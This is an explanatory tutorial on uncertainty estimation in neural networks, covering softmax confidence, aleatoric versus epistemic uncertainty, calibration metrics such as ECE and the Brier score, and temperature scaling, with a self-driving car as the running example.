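# Uncertainty estimation in neural networks and when to trust a learned system

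## What it means to trust a learned system's output

Uncertainty estimation in neural networks means attaching to each output a measure of how likely it is to be wrong. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the function's outputs agree with a large set of examples with known answers. The trained network can classify images, transcribe speech or steer a car, but nobody has written down the rule it follows, and engineers cannot find the cases where it will go wrong by reading the weights. They need another way to judge whether to trust each output.

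A good uncertainty estimate lets a person or a program act on the outputs that are probably right and treat the rest differently, for instance by collecting more data or by abstaining, which means declining to act and often handing the case to a human. The estimate alone does not determine what to do, because "a prediction is not a decision", as Henning (2026) writes in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Henning gives the example of a 20% chance of rain, which has different implications for a wedding and a walk.

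The running example is a simplified self-driving car with one camera and four software components. A detector takes each camera frame and outputs boxes around the objects in it, with a class for each box, such as pedestrian or cyclist. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that forty detections become one pedestrian with a position and a walking speed. A path predictor takes the tracks and outputs where each object may go in the next few seconds. A planner uses those possible paths to choose the car's steering and braking.

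Some researchers study driving software in roughly this form, as in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026). Others replace the chain with a single "end-to-end" model that goes from sensor data to a driving path, as in *SUPER-AD* (2025). The four-part car is the more useful example here because we can see where each part passes its output to the next.

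### From scores to probabilities

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, write a network as a function f with weights θ that maps an input x to an output y. In a classifier, which picks one class from a fixed list, the last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class. These scores, or logits, can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

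pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the score for class k, pₖ is its probability, and K is the number of classes.

Suppose the car's detector has three classes, and for one box it outputs a score of 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for lamp post. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 23.8. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 84.4% for pedestrian, 11.4% for cyclist and 4.2% for lamp post. These percentages are the predictive distribution, the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers for one input. The detector's answer is "pedestrian", and its confidence is 84.4%, the probability it assigns to that answer being correct.

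Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Subtracting ten from each, to get −7, −9 and −10, gives the same 84.4%. If low scores for every class meant that the box matched none of them very well, softmax would discard that information. It divides 100% among the listed classes and leaves nothing for "something else". Padhy and colleagues (2020) call this a closed-world assumption in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*.

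A network can also become much more confident without changing any of its answers, because confidence depends on the overall size of the scores. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but raises the confidence to 98.0%.

### What training for likelihood rewards

Training needs a loss, which measures how bad the current outputs are. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the box in the example does hold a pedestrian, the loss is 0.17. If it holds a lamp post, the loss is 3.17. The total over the training set is the negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy, and minimising it means choosing the weights under which the known labels are most probable. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites Bridle's 1989 work for the pairing of this loss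 with softmax.

In theory, this procedure should produce correct probabilities. If 70% of a large set of blurry boxes that all look alike contain a pedestrian, a network that outputs probability q for "pedestrian" on all of them has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard general result that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the network outputs the true probabilities.

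The problem is that "in expectation" refers to an average over every input the network might receive, whereas a real training set is finite and a typical image occurs in it once, with one label. A large network can fit all of those labels, including the odd ones. After that, it can reduce the loss only by pushing every confidence towards 100%. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the scores, which in the example above cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the answer. Because the network no longer makes mistakes on the training set, the extra confidence doesn't increase the loss on any training example.

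Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer network they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's probabilities got worse while its accuracy improved. Its loss on test images rose, but the share of test images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models, including the language model Llama3-8B as they fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers, was best early in training and then deteriorated, while accuracy improved little. They also took an image classifier at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and sorted images into high-confidence and low-confidence groups. As ordinary training continued, confidence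 in the second group rose until it nearly matched that in the first, which mostly erased the classifier's earlier distinction between easy and hard images.

Neural networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested several recent image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found that their confidence on familiar kinds of image tended to be too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older model (86.2% versus 81.8%) but worse calibrated. Likelihood training does not determine the size or direction of the calibration error, so someone has to measure both for each model.

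### Inputs that the training data did not prepare for

The discussion so far concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, but in use the source often changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In this kind of shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, so a pedestrian in the dark should still be labelled as a pedestrian. The paper's other examples include a camera that starts to produce blurred images, heavier fog than the designers had planned for, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

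The argument for likelihood training does not apply to night images. Training minimised the average loss over images taken almost entirely in daytime, so the network's probabilities for night images could be almost anything without noticeably raising that average.

An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the model was trained on. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car developed for the European market. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. Softmax will still divide all the probability between "cat" and "dog". Distribution shift is a related concept, but it can occur without any out-of-distribution input, as when a town has three times as many cyclists as the training data, though each cyclist may look ordinary. An out-of-distribution input can also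 appear without a shift, such as an overturned boat trailer on a road where nothing else has changed.

A network's confidence can be very high on inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on real digits that it got wrong. These numbers are useless as probabilities, but they can still help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. When one real digit and one noise image were chosen at random, the digit had the higher confidence about nine times in ten.

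*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input pushes confidence toward 100%. The units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one last region and stays there. Within that region the scores change linearly, so for almost any starting input the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and confidence rises with it.

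Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up forever. It does establish that nothing in this design makes confidence fall as inputs get further from the training data. If confidence falls in practice, that is a chance by-product of training or the result of a method added on purpose. Such methods help but are not fully reliable. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a digit classifier with one of them and then gave it pictures of clothing. The uncertainty was correctly higher for most of the clothing, but it was still very low for some garments.

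### Three decisions that go by the name of trust

Trusting a learned system can mean any of three decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes two of them: trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The third is relying on a whole system, such as the car with all four of its components, to do its job.

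An uncertainty estimate directly addresses the decision whether to act on a single output. Both the estimate and the decision change from one input to the next. For example, when the detector outputs "pedestrian" with 84% confidence for one box in one frame, the car has to brake or carry on. Guo and colleagues use almost the same case, in which the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the detection network is not confident about what is ahead.

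Deploying a model means relying on it for inputs that mostly nobody has seen yet, and the confidence of individual outputs can be no help in deciding whether to do so. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier (not a neural network, though the problem is the same) trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but its individual predictions turned out to rely on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A confidence score would probably not have revealed the problem, since the shortcut also worked on the test messages. An uncertainty estimate is evidence about how a model will perform in deployment only after someone has checked the estimate on many inputs like those the model will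 meet in use, and even then it is one piece of evidence among several.

Anyone relying on a system needs to consider system failure, which is a bad outcome of the whole system at its task, whichever component or combination of components caused it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) distinguishes system failure from component failure using the example of an aircraft warning system. While the aircraft taxis, a network searches camera images for No Entry signs. The crew gets an alert only if a further step confirms that enough of twelve successive images show a sign. The component as a whole can therefore still catch a sign that the network misses in one image. If the component misses the sign altogether, the pilot may still see it, because the pilot's own lookout remains the main safeguard.

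A system can also fail when the learned component's output is correct. Pai's list of causes of failure includes combinations of component failures, common-cause failures, unwanted interactions between parts, and mistakes in the requirements. In the car, the detector might correctly output "pedestrian" with 97% confidence while the tracker merges her with a passing cyclist, so the planner steers for a gap that will not exist. The detector's uncertainty estimate is fine in this case, but it covers only whether the object is a pedestrian, and the passengers care about whether the car will drive safely.

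When can a person or a program rely on a network's estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong? And if every component of a system has a good estimate of this kind, how much can we infer about whether the whole system will fail?

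## Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Researchers usually divide a network's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and it remains even for someone who knows exactly how the data arise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model of the data is right. Researchers usually say that more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and much of the recent argument over the two terms is about that claim.

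### Two coins and a blurred image

A fair coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Even after ten thousand tosses, the chance of heads on the next one is still 50%. A bent coin might have any chance of heads from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is again 50%, but this time because the coin's bias is unknown, which is epistemic uncertainty. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the best estimate is about 70%. Most of the epistemic uncertainty is gone, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, because each toss of a coin with that bias is still random.

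Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat a similar contrast between a weather forecaster who is certain that the chance of rain is 50% and one whose estimate of 20% rests on little data. They add that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide right away. A gambler with one bet on the next toss should treat the two coins alike, but the difference matters if the gambler can toss the coin a few times before betting.

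The uncertainty about the blurred image is harder to classify. Suppose that half the boxes that look exactly like this one contain a pedestrian and the other half contain a lamp post. A million more images from the same camera would only confirm the 50%, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But a second, sharper camera would show which object is there in most of these cases.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the example of a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of the difference. However, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates that adding a feature can lower aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty. A second feature can separate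 two overlapping classes, but the same examples then cover a smaller share of the input space. Similarly, a detector with two cameras would have to learn from pairs of images, and its training data would cover a smaller share of the possible pairs than of the possible single images.

### Learning how noisy each input is

A classifier can express noise by giving two classes 50% each, but a network that outputs a single number has no way to express it. If the car's path predictor outputs only that a pedestrian will be 3 metres further along the pavement in two seconds, that output doesn't indicate whether the planner should allow for an error of 20 centimetres or 2 metres. Nix and Weigend addressed this in 1994 by giving the network a second output for the variance, and Kendall and Gal applied the idea to deep networks for computer vision in 2017. Valdenegro-Toro calls the design a two-head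 architecture, with one output for the mean μ and another for the variance σ², which can differ for every input.

Nobody has to label the training examples with their noise, because the loss is enough to teach it. For a true value y, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors in the first term but increases the second term. If the prediction is off by 2 metres, the loss is 2.92 at σ = 1, 2.11 at σ = 2 and 2.43 at σ = 4, and it is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. The error of a single case isn't available in advance, so the network minimises its average loss by outputting a variance equal to the average squared error over cases that look alike. That variance might be small for a pedestrian walking beside a wall and large for one hesitating at a kerb.

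The variance σ² that a network learns to output includes every recurring error, whatever its cause. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a formula for the expected excess loss, which is smallest when σ² equals the true variance plus the squared error of the mean. Suppose pedestrians' positions scatter with a variance of 1 m², and the predictor is always 2 metres off because it can only extrapolate in straight lines. The learned variance will be 5 m², four-fifths of which comes from the network's own error. The learned variance is also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which regression models output a constant variance for out-of-distribution inputs.

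### Splitting the entropy

To measure epistemic uncertainty, researchers compare several models that all fit the training data. These can be separately trained networks, or samples from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data. The measure also needs a unit, and the usual choice is entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have 50% each. For a set of models, it splits exactly into two parts:

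H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(answer; weights)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy on the right is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the last term, the mutual information between the answer and the weights, is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is how much, on average, finding out which model is right would reduce the uncertainty about the answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace this reading of the formula to work by Yarin Gal in 2016 and 2017.

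Take two sets of three models, each of which has to tell whether a box contains a pedestrian:

| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pedestrian" from each model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.65 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.35 bits |

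A prediction of 0.1 or 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreeing models average (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.65 bits, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.35 bits. Anyone who sees only the average prediction cannot tell the two sets apart. Heiss and colleagues compare the agreeing models to several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the disagreeing models to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

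The size of each part depends on the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits variance instead of entropy. For the disagreeing models, the total variance of 0.25 divides into 0.143 for noise and 0.107 for disagreement, so disagreement is 43% of the total, compared with 35% under entropy. Alamri and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of loss. Logarithmic loss leads to entropy and squared error leads to variance, so the appropriate measure depends on which errors matter most.

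Researchers disagree more deeply about whether mutual information measures ignorance at all. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always landing heads or always landing tails. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. But some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and by that measure it is close to zero, since only two are left. For the bent coin with every bias equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, although the learner knows nothing about the bias. However, mutual information correctly measures how much the next toss would reveal about the coin, which is everything for the first coin and very little for the bent one.

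### Correcting noise and disagreement separately

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses the split between noise and ignorance to correct the confidence of a set of trained classifiers. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores of the set's averaged prediction by one constant, which raises or lowers the uncertainty everywhere. This doesn't help if the set overstates the noise and understates the ignorance, because reducing one error makes the other worse.

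JUCAL divides every model's scores by a constant, c₁, and multiplies the distance between each model's scores and the average across models by a second constant, c₂. It then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax and averages the probabilities. It picks the values of c₁ and c₂ that give the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out examples.

Suppose two models favour "pedestrian" over "lamp post" by score margins of 1 and 3. Their average confidence is 84%. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the margins become 0 and 4, and the average confidence falls to 74%. Two models that both have a margin of 2 stay at 88% for any c₂, because c₂ scales only the disagreement between models and these two agree.

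Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on fine-tuned language models that classify text. With sets of 50 models, JUCAL had a lower loss than the uncorrected and temperature-scaled sets on all twelve datasets. Five models with JUCAL beat 50 temperature-scaled models on most of them. In the textbook account, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and the estimates mostly followed this pattern. When the models had the full training data instead of a tenth of it, the epistemic estimate of the 50-model sets fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decrease. This is decent evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful, though it doesn't establish that either estimate is the right size.

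### The line depends on the inputs and the model

One objection to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is that it depends on which sensors are available. If aleatoric uncertainty is whatever more data cannot remove, then uncertainty that a second camera could remove is aleatoric for an engineer limited to one camera and epistemic for an engineer who can add another. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the distinction a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data.

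Changing the model has a similar effect. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, which leaves some error even with infinite data. Some researchers call this error aleatoric, because no straight line can do better, and others call it epistemic, because a curve could. The paper's other example is a chatbot that receives a vague question. The uncertainty about the answer is reducible while the chatbot can ask for clarification, and arguably becomes irreducible once it stops asking. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

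One reply is that the distinction can be relative and still coherent. The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is much clearer once the inputs and the class of models are fixed. Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 defence by Sale and colleagues, who argue that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Even Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms for uses such as choosing which examples to label next, provided that researchers define them each time. This seems right, and the definitions matter in practice, because a team that takes "aleatoric" to mean "nothing can be done" may never try the second camera.

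### The two measurements nearly coincide

Other critics accept the distinction but deny that the entropy formula measures it. If the two terms measured different things, many images would score high on one and low on the other. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between the terms of 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

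Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that both terms are estimates from finite data and can be badly wrong. In the example of the three disagreeing models, the true noise is 0.47 bits if the model with 0.9 is right and 1 bit if the model with 0.5 is right. The 0.65 bits in the table is the average of the three models' noise estimates. Models that disagree about the answer often also disagree about how noisy it is, so ignorance in the model can distort the estimate of noise.

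It may still be possible to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the correlation between the estimates to 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier with a score for how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data. This distance score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about the label, as a purely epistemic measure should be. It was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers had trained it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level.

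*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains two outputs through separate sets of weights, one to predict the model's errors and the other to predict the ambiguity of the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two outputs on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The approach needs a record of how ambiguous each label is, which an ordinary training set with one label per image doesn't have.

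### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition contradicts the mutual-information measure. The proof uses two regions. All the training data come from region A, where labels are fair coin flips. In region B, the labels are either all heads or all tails, depending on a hidden setting. The task is to predict a label in B.

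The setting determines the answer, so the noise term is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. By the standard measure, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can reduce, and labels from A carry no information about the setting. With only those labels, the 1 bit remains and none of it counts as epistemic, although a single label from B would remove all of it.

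One could object that "enough data" was always meant to include data from B. Young answers that reducibility then depends on where the new data come from, which is the paper's main point, and that common practice takes the phrase literally. Some systems, for example, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. Young proposes separating epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source can remove from uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove. The problem also arises when B is rare but not missing. If one training example in a million comes from B, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after half a million examples.

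Young also shows that disagreement among trained networks can miss this kind of ignorance. In a version where labels in B follow the hidden setting 90% of the time, the correct mutual information is 0.53 bits. Young trained sets of eight small networks on this problem, and every network converged to 50%, the answer with the lowest expected loss. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits, although training had provided no information about the setting. This is a toy problem, and the proof assumes that training leads every network to the same best answer. Networks trained on one fixed dataset may keep disagreeing, but Young proves that in a linear model, how much they disagree then depends on the size of the random starting weights.

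Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the two-way split with a more specific quantity, the expected fall in uncertainty given a loss, a learning method and a plan for gathering data. They also explain why mutual information can be useful despite its faults. In their simulations, it was a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but a better estimate of how much the next example would reduce uncertainty about the weights, which is what matters when choosing the next example to label.

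### When every model in the set is wrong

Disagreement measures how far models are from each other, not from the truth. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty about which model in a class is best from uncertainty about whether the class is the right one. Disagreement can reflect only the first. If straight lines are fitted to a curve, the plausible lines converge as data accumulate, so their disagreement goes to zero but their error does not. A variance output may include this error, as in the 5 m² example, but it then counts the error as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that methods for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty often neglect this error, which statisticians call model bias.

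Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measured how much epistemic uncertainty the methods miss. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outputs from known random processes, so they could calculate which functions were still plausible given the training data. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared distance between the network's prediction and the average of those functions. If the variance is 0.25 m² and the prediction is 2 metres from the average, the epistemic uncertainty is 4.25 m², but a method that captures only the spread of the functions will give 0.25 m². Most of the 17 methods tested followed the spread more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty.

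In a real task, nobody knows the process that generated the data, so nobody can calculate the missing part this way. Alamri and colleagues call it grounding, and note that it generally requires knowledge of the truth. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is "not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model".

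## Calibration and ranking

The true uncertainty of a real prediction is unknown, but with enough labelled examples we can compare a network's confidence with how often it is right. Calibration is the agreement between the two. Ranking quality is how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A network can have either property without the other, and both differ from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct.

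### What calibration requires

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Among boxes that the detector labels with 80% confidence, 80% must have the right class, and the same must hold at every other confidence level. This condition covers only the chosen class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with full calibration, which applies to the whole predictive distribution. If the detector outputs 84% pedestrian, 11% cyclist and 4% lamp post for many boxes, full calibration requires those shares of pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts among them. The weaker condition allows any split between cyclists and lamp posts, which could matter to a planner because cyclists move and lamp posts don't. Most published measurements use the weaker condition.

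A detector that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is far less accurate than a miscalibrated detector that is right 99% of the time with 90% confidence.

A forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated but doesn't rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. If 70% of the detector's answers are correct, someone could attach "70%" to every one of them and be perfectly calibrated, but the number wouldn't help anyone decide which boxes to check, because every box would have the same one. Conversely, halving every confidence ruins the calibration of a good detector but leaves the order of its answers, and so its ranking quality, unchanged.

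### Four measures on ten predictions

Here are ten invented outputs from the car's detector:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n_b:

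ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With one bin for each confidence value, the accuracies are 1.0 and 0.4. Both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2, or 20%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The five answers at 0.8 contribute 0.04 each, the two correct ones at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 1.6, and the Brier score is 0.16. Lower is better. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard way to split it:

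Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b / n)(accuracy_b − a)², which measures how far the bins differ from the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.09.
- Reliability is Σ (n_b / n)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)², a squared calibration error. Here it is 0.04. Despite the name, lower is better.

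These add up to 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.16. The split is exact here because all predictions in a bin have the same confidence.

The log score is the negative log-likelihood from training, averaged over the test examples. For right and wrong answers it is

log score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

AUROC measures ranking quality. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

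AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, and the other six are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. The AUROC summarizes the ranking across all thresholds for accepting an answer, whereas a risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at each threshold.

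Two alternatives to the detector's own confidence are worth scoring on the same ten boxes:

| Confidence attached to the boxes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| The base rate, 0.7 for every box | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Corrected values, 1.0 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By ECE alone, the base rate looks perfect and the detector looks poor. The Brier score puts the detector ahead, because the detector's resolution is worth more than its calibration error costs. Correcting the two values removes the reliability term of 0.04 and leaves the ranking alone. (Nobody should actually state 100% on the strength of five boxes.)

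### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct and the forecaster states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives 0.21 and stating 0.99 gives 0.29. The log score is proper too. The average absolute error, which looks like a reasonable measure, isn't. With q = 0.7 it is 0.42 for the honest forecaster and 0.30 for one who states 100%, so it rewards exaggeration.

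The two proper scores, Brier and log, differ most on rare events. Suppose a child runs into the road in one frame out of 1,000. A forecaster who always predicts a probability of zero has an expected Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who always predicts 0.1%, but an infinite expected log score. Ovadia and colleagues note drawbacks of both scores. The Brier score is insensitive to infrequent events, and the log score can put too much weight on very small probabilities. For a safety system, the log score's heavy penalty seems closer to what engineers want, although a single wrong label can dominate the result.

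Proper scores mix calibration with the ability to tell classes apart, so a network with a lower Brier score than another may be better calibrated or just better at the task. Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a single network's score before and after correcting its probabilities. A correction that uses only the network's outputs can't add information about the image, so any improvement in the score must come from calibration.

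### How binned calibration error misleads

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If the ten boxes above go into a single bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE falls from 0.2 to zero. Underconfidence on one half cancels overconfidence on the other. Merging bins can hide miscalibration in this way, but it cannot increase the ECE.

Small samples push the ECE estimate up instead. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In a bin of five boxes, its observed accuracy will differ from 80% by an average of 13 percentage points by chance alone. With 500 boxes, the average difference is 1.4 points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance errors accumulate, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive value, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds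 that the same model's ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, so values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable.

The effect can reverse a finding. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, plotted ECE against classification error for a family of image classifiers. The more accurate networks looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others, because the upward bias is smaller for accurate networks.

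Some problems with calibration error come from its definition and would remain with unlimited data. Suppose half of all boxes hold pedestrians, and the detector gives those boxes a 51% probability of "pedestrian" and the rest 49%. The calibration error is 0.49, because every 51% box holds a pedestrian and no 49% box does. Moving each output by one percentage point, to 50%, makes the detector perfectly calibrated but useless. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites the general result, by Błasiok and colleagues, that a model arbitrarily close to calibrated can have a calibration error of almost one half. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a good estimate of the squared calibration error from a finite sample.

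The choice of metric affects which correction methods look good. In nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta and colleagues found that methods which sort predictions into bins and replace each confidence with a bin average did well on 15-bin ECE, but on several of the benchmarks they made the Brier score worse than no correction. ECE is still useful as a rough diagnostic, but a claim that one method beats another needs evidence from a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

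### Temperature scaling and the 2017 results

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues repeated the check in 2017 with the much larger networks then in use, on six image datasets and three collections of text. They trained each network, fitted several corrections to its probabilities on a validation set, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins on a separate test set. For CIFAR-100, they used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

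Temperature scaling, the correction they recommended, divides every score by one positive constant T before softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

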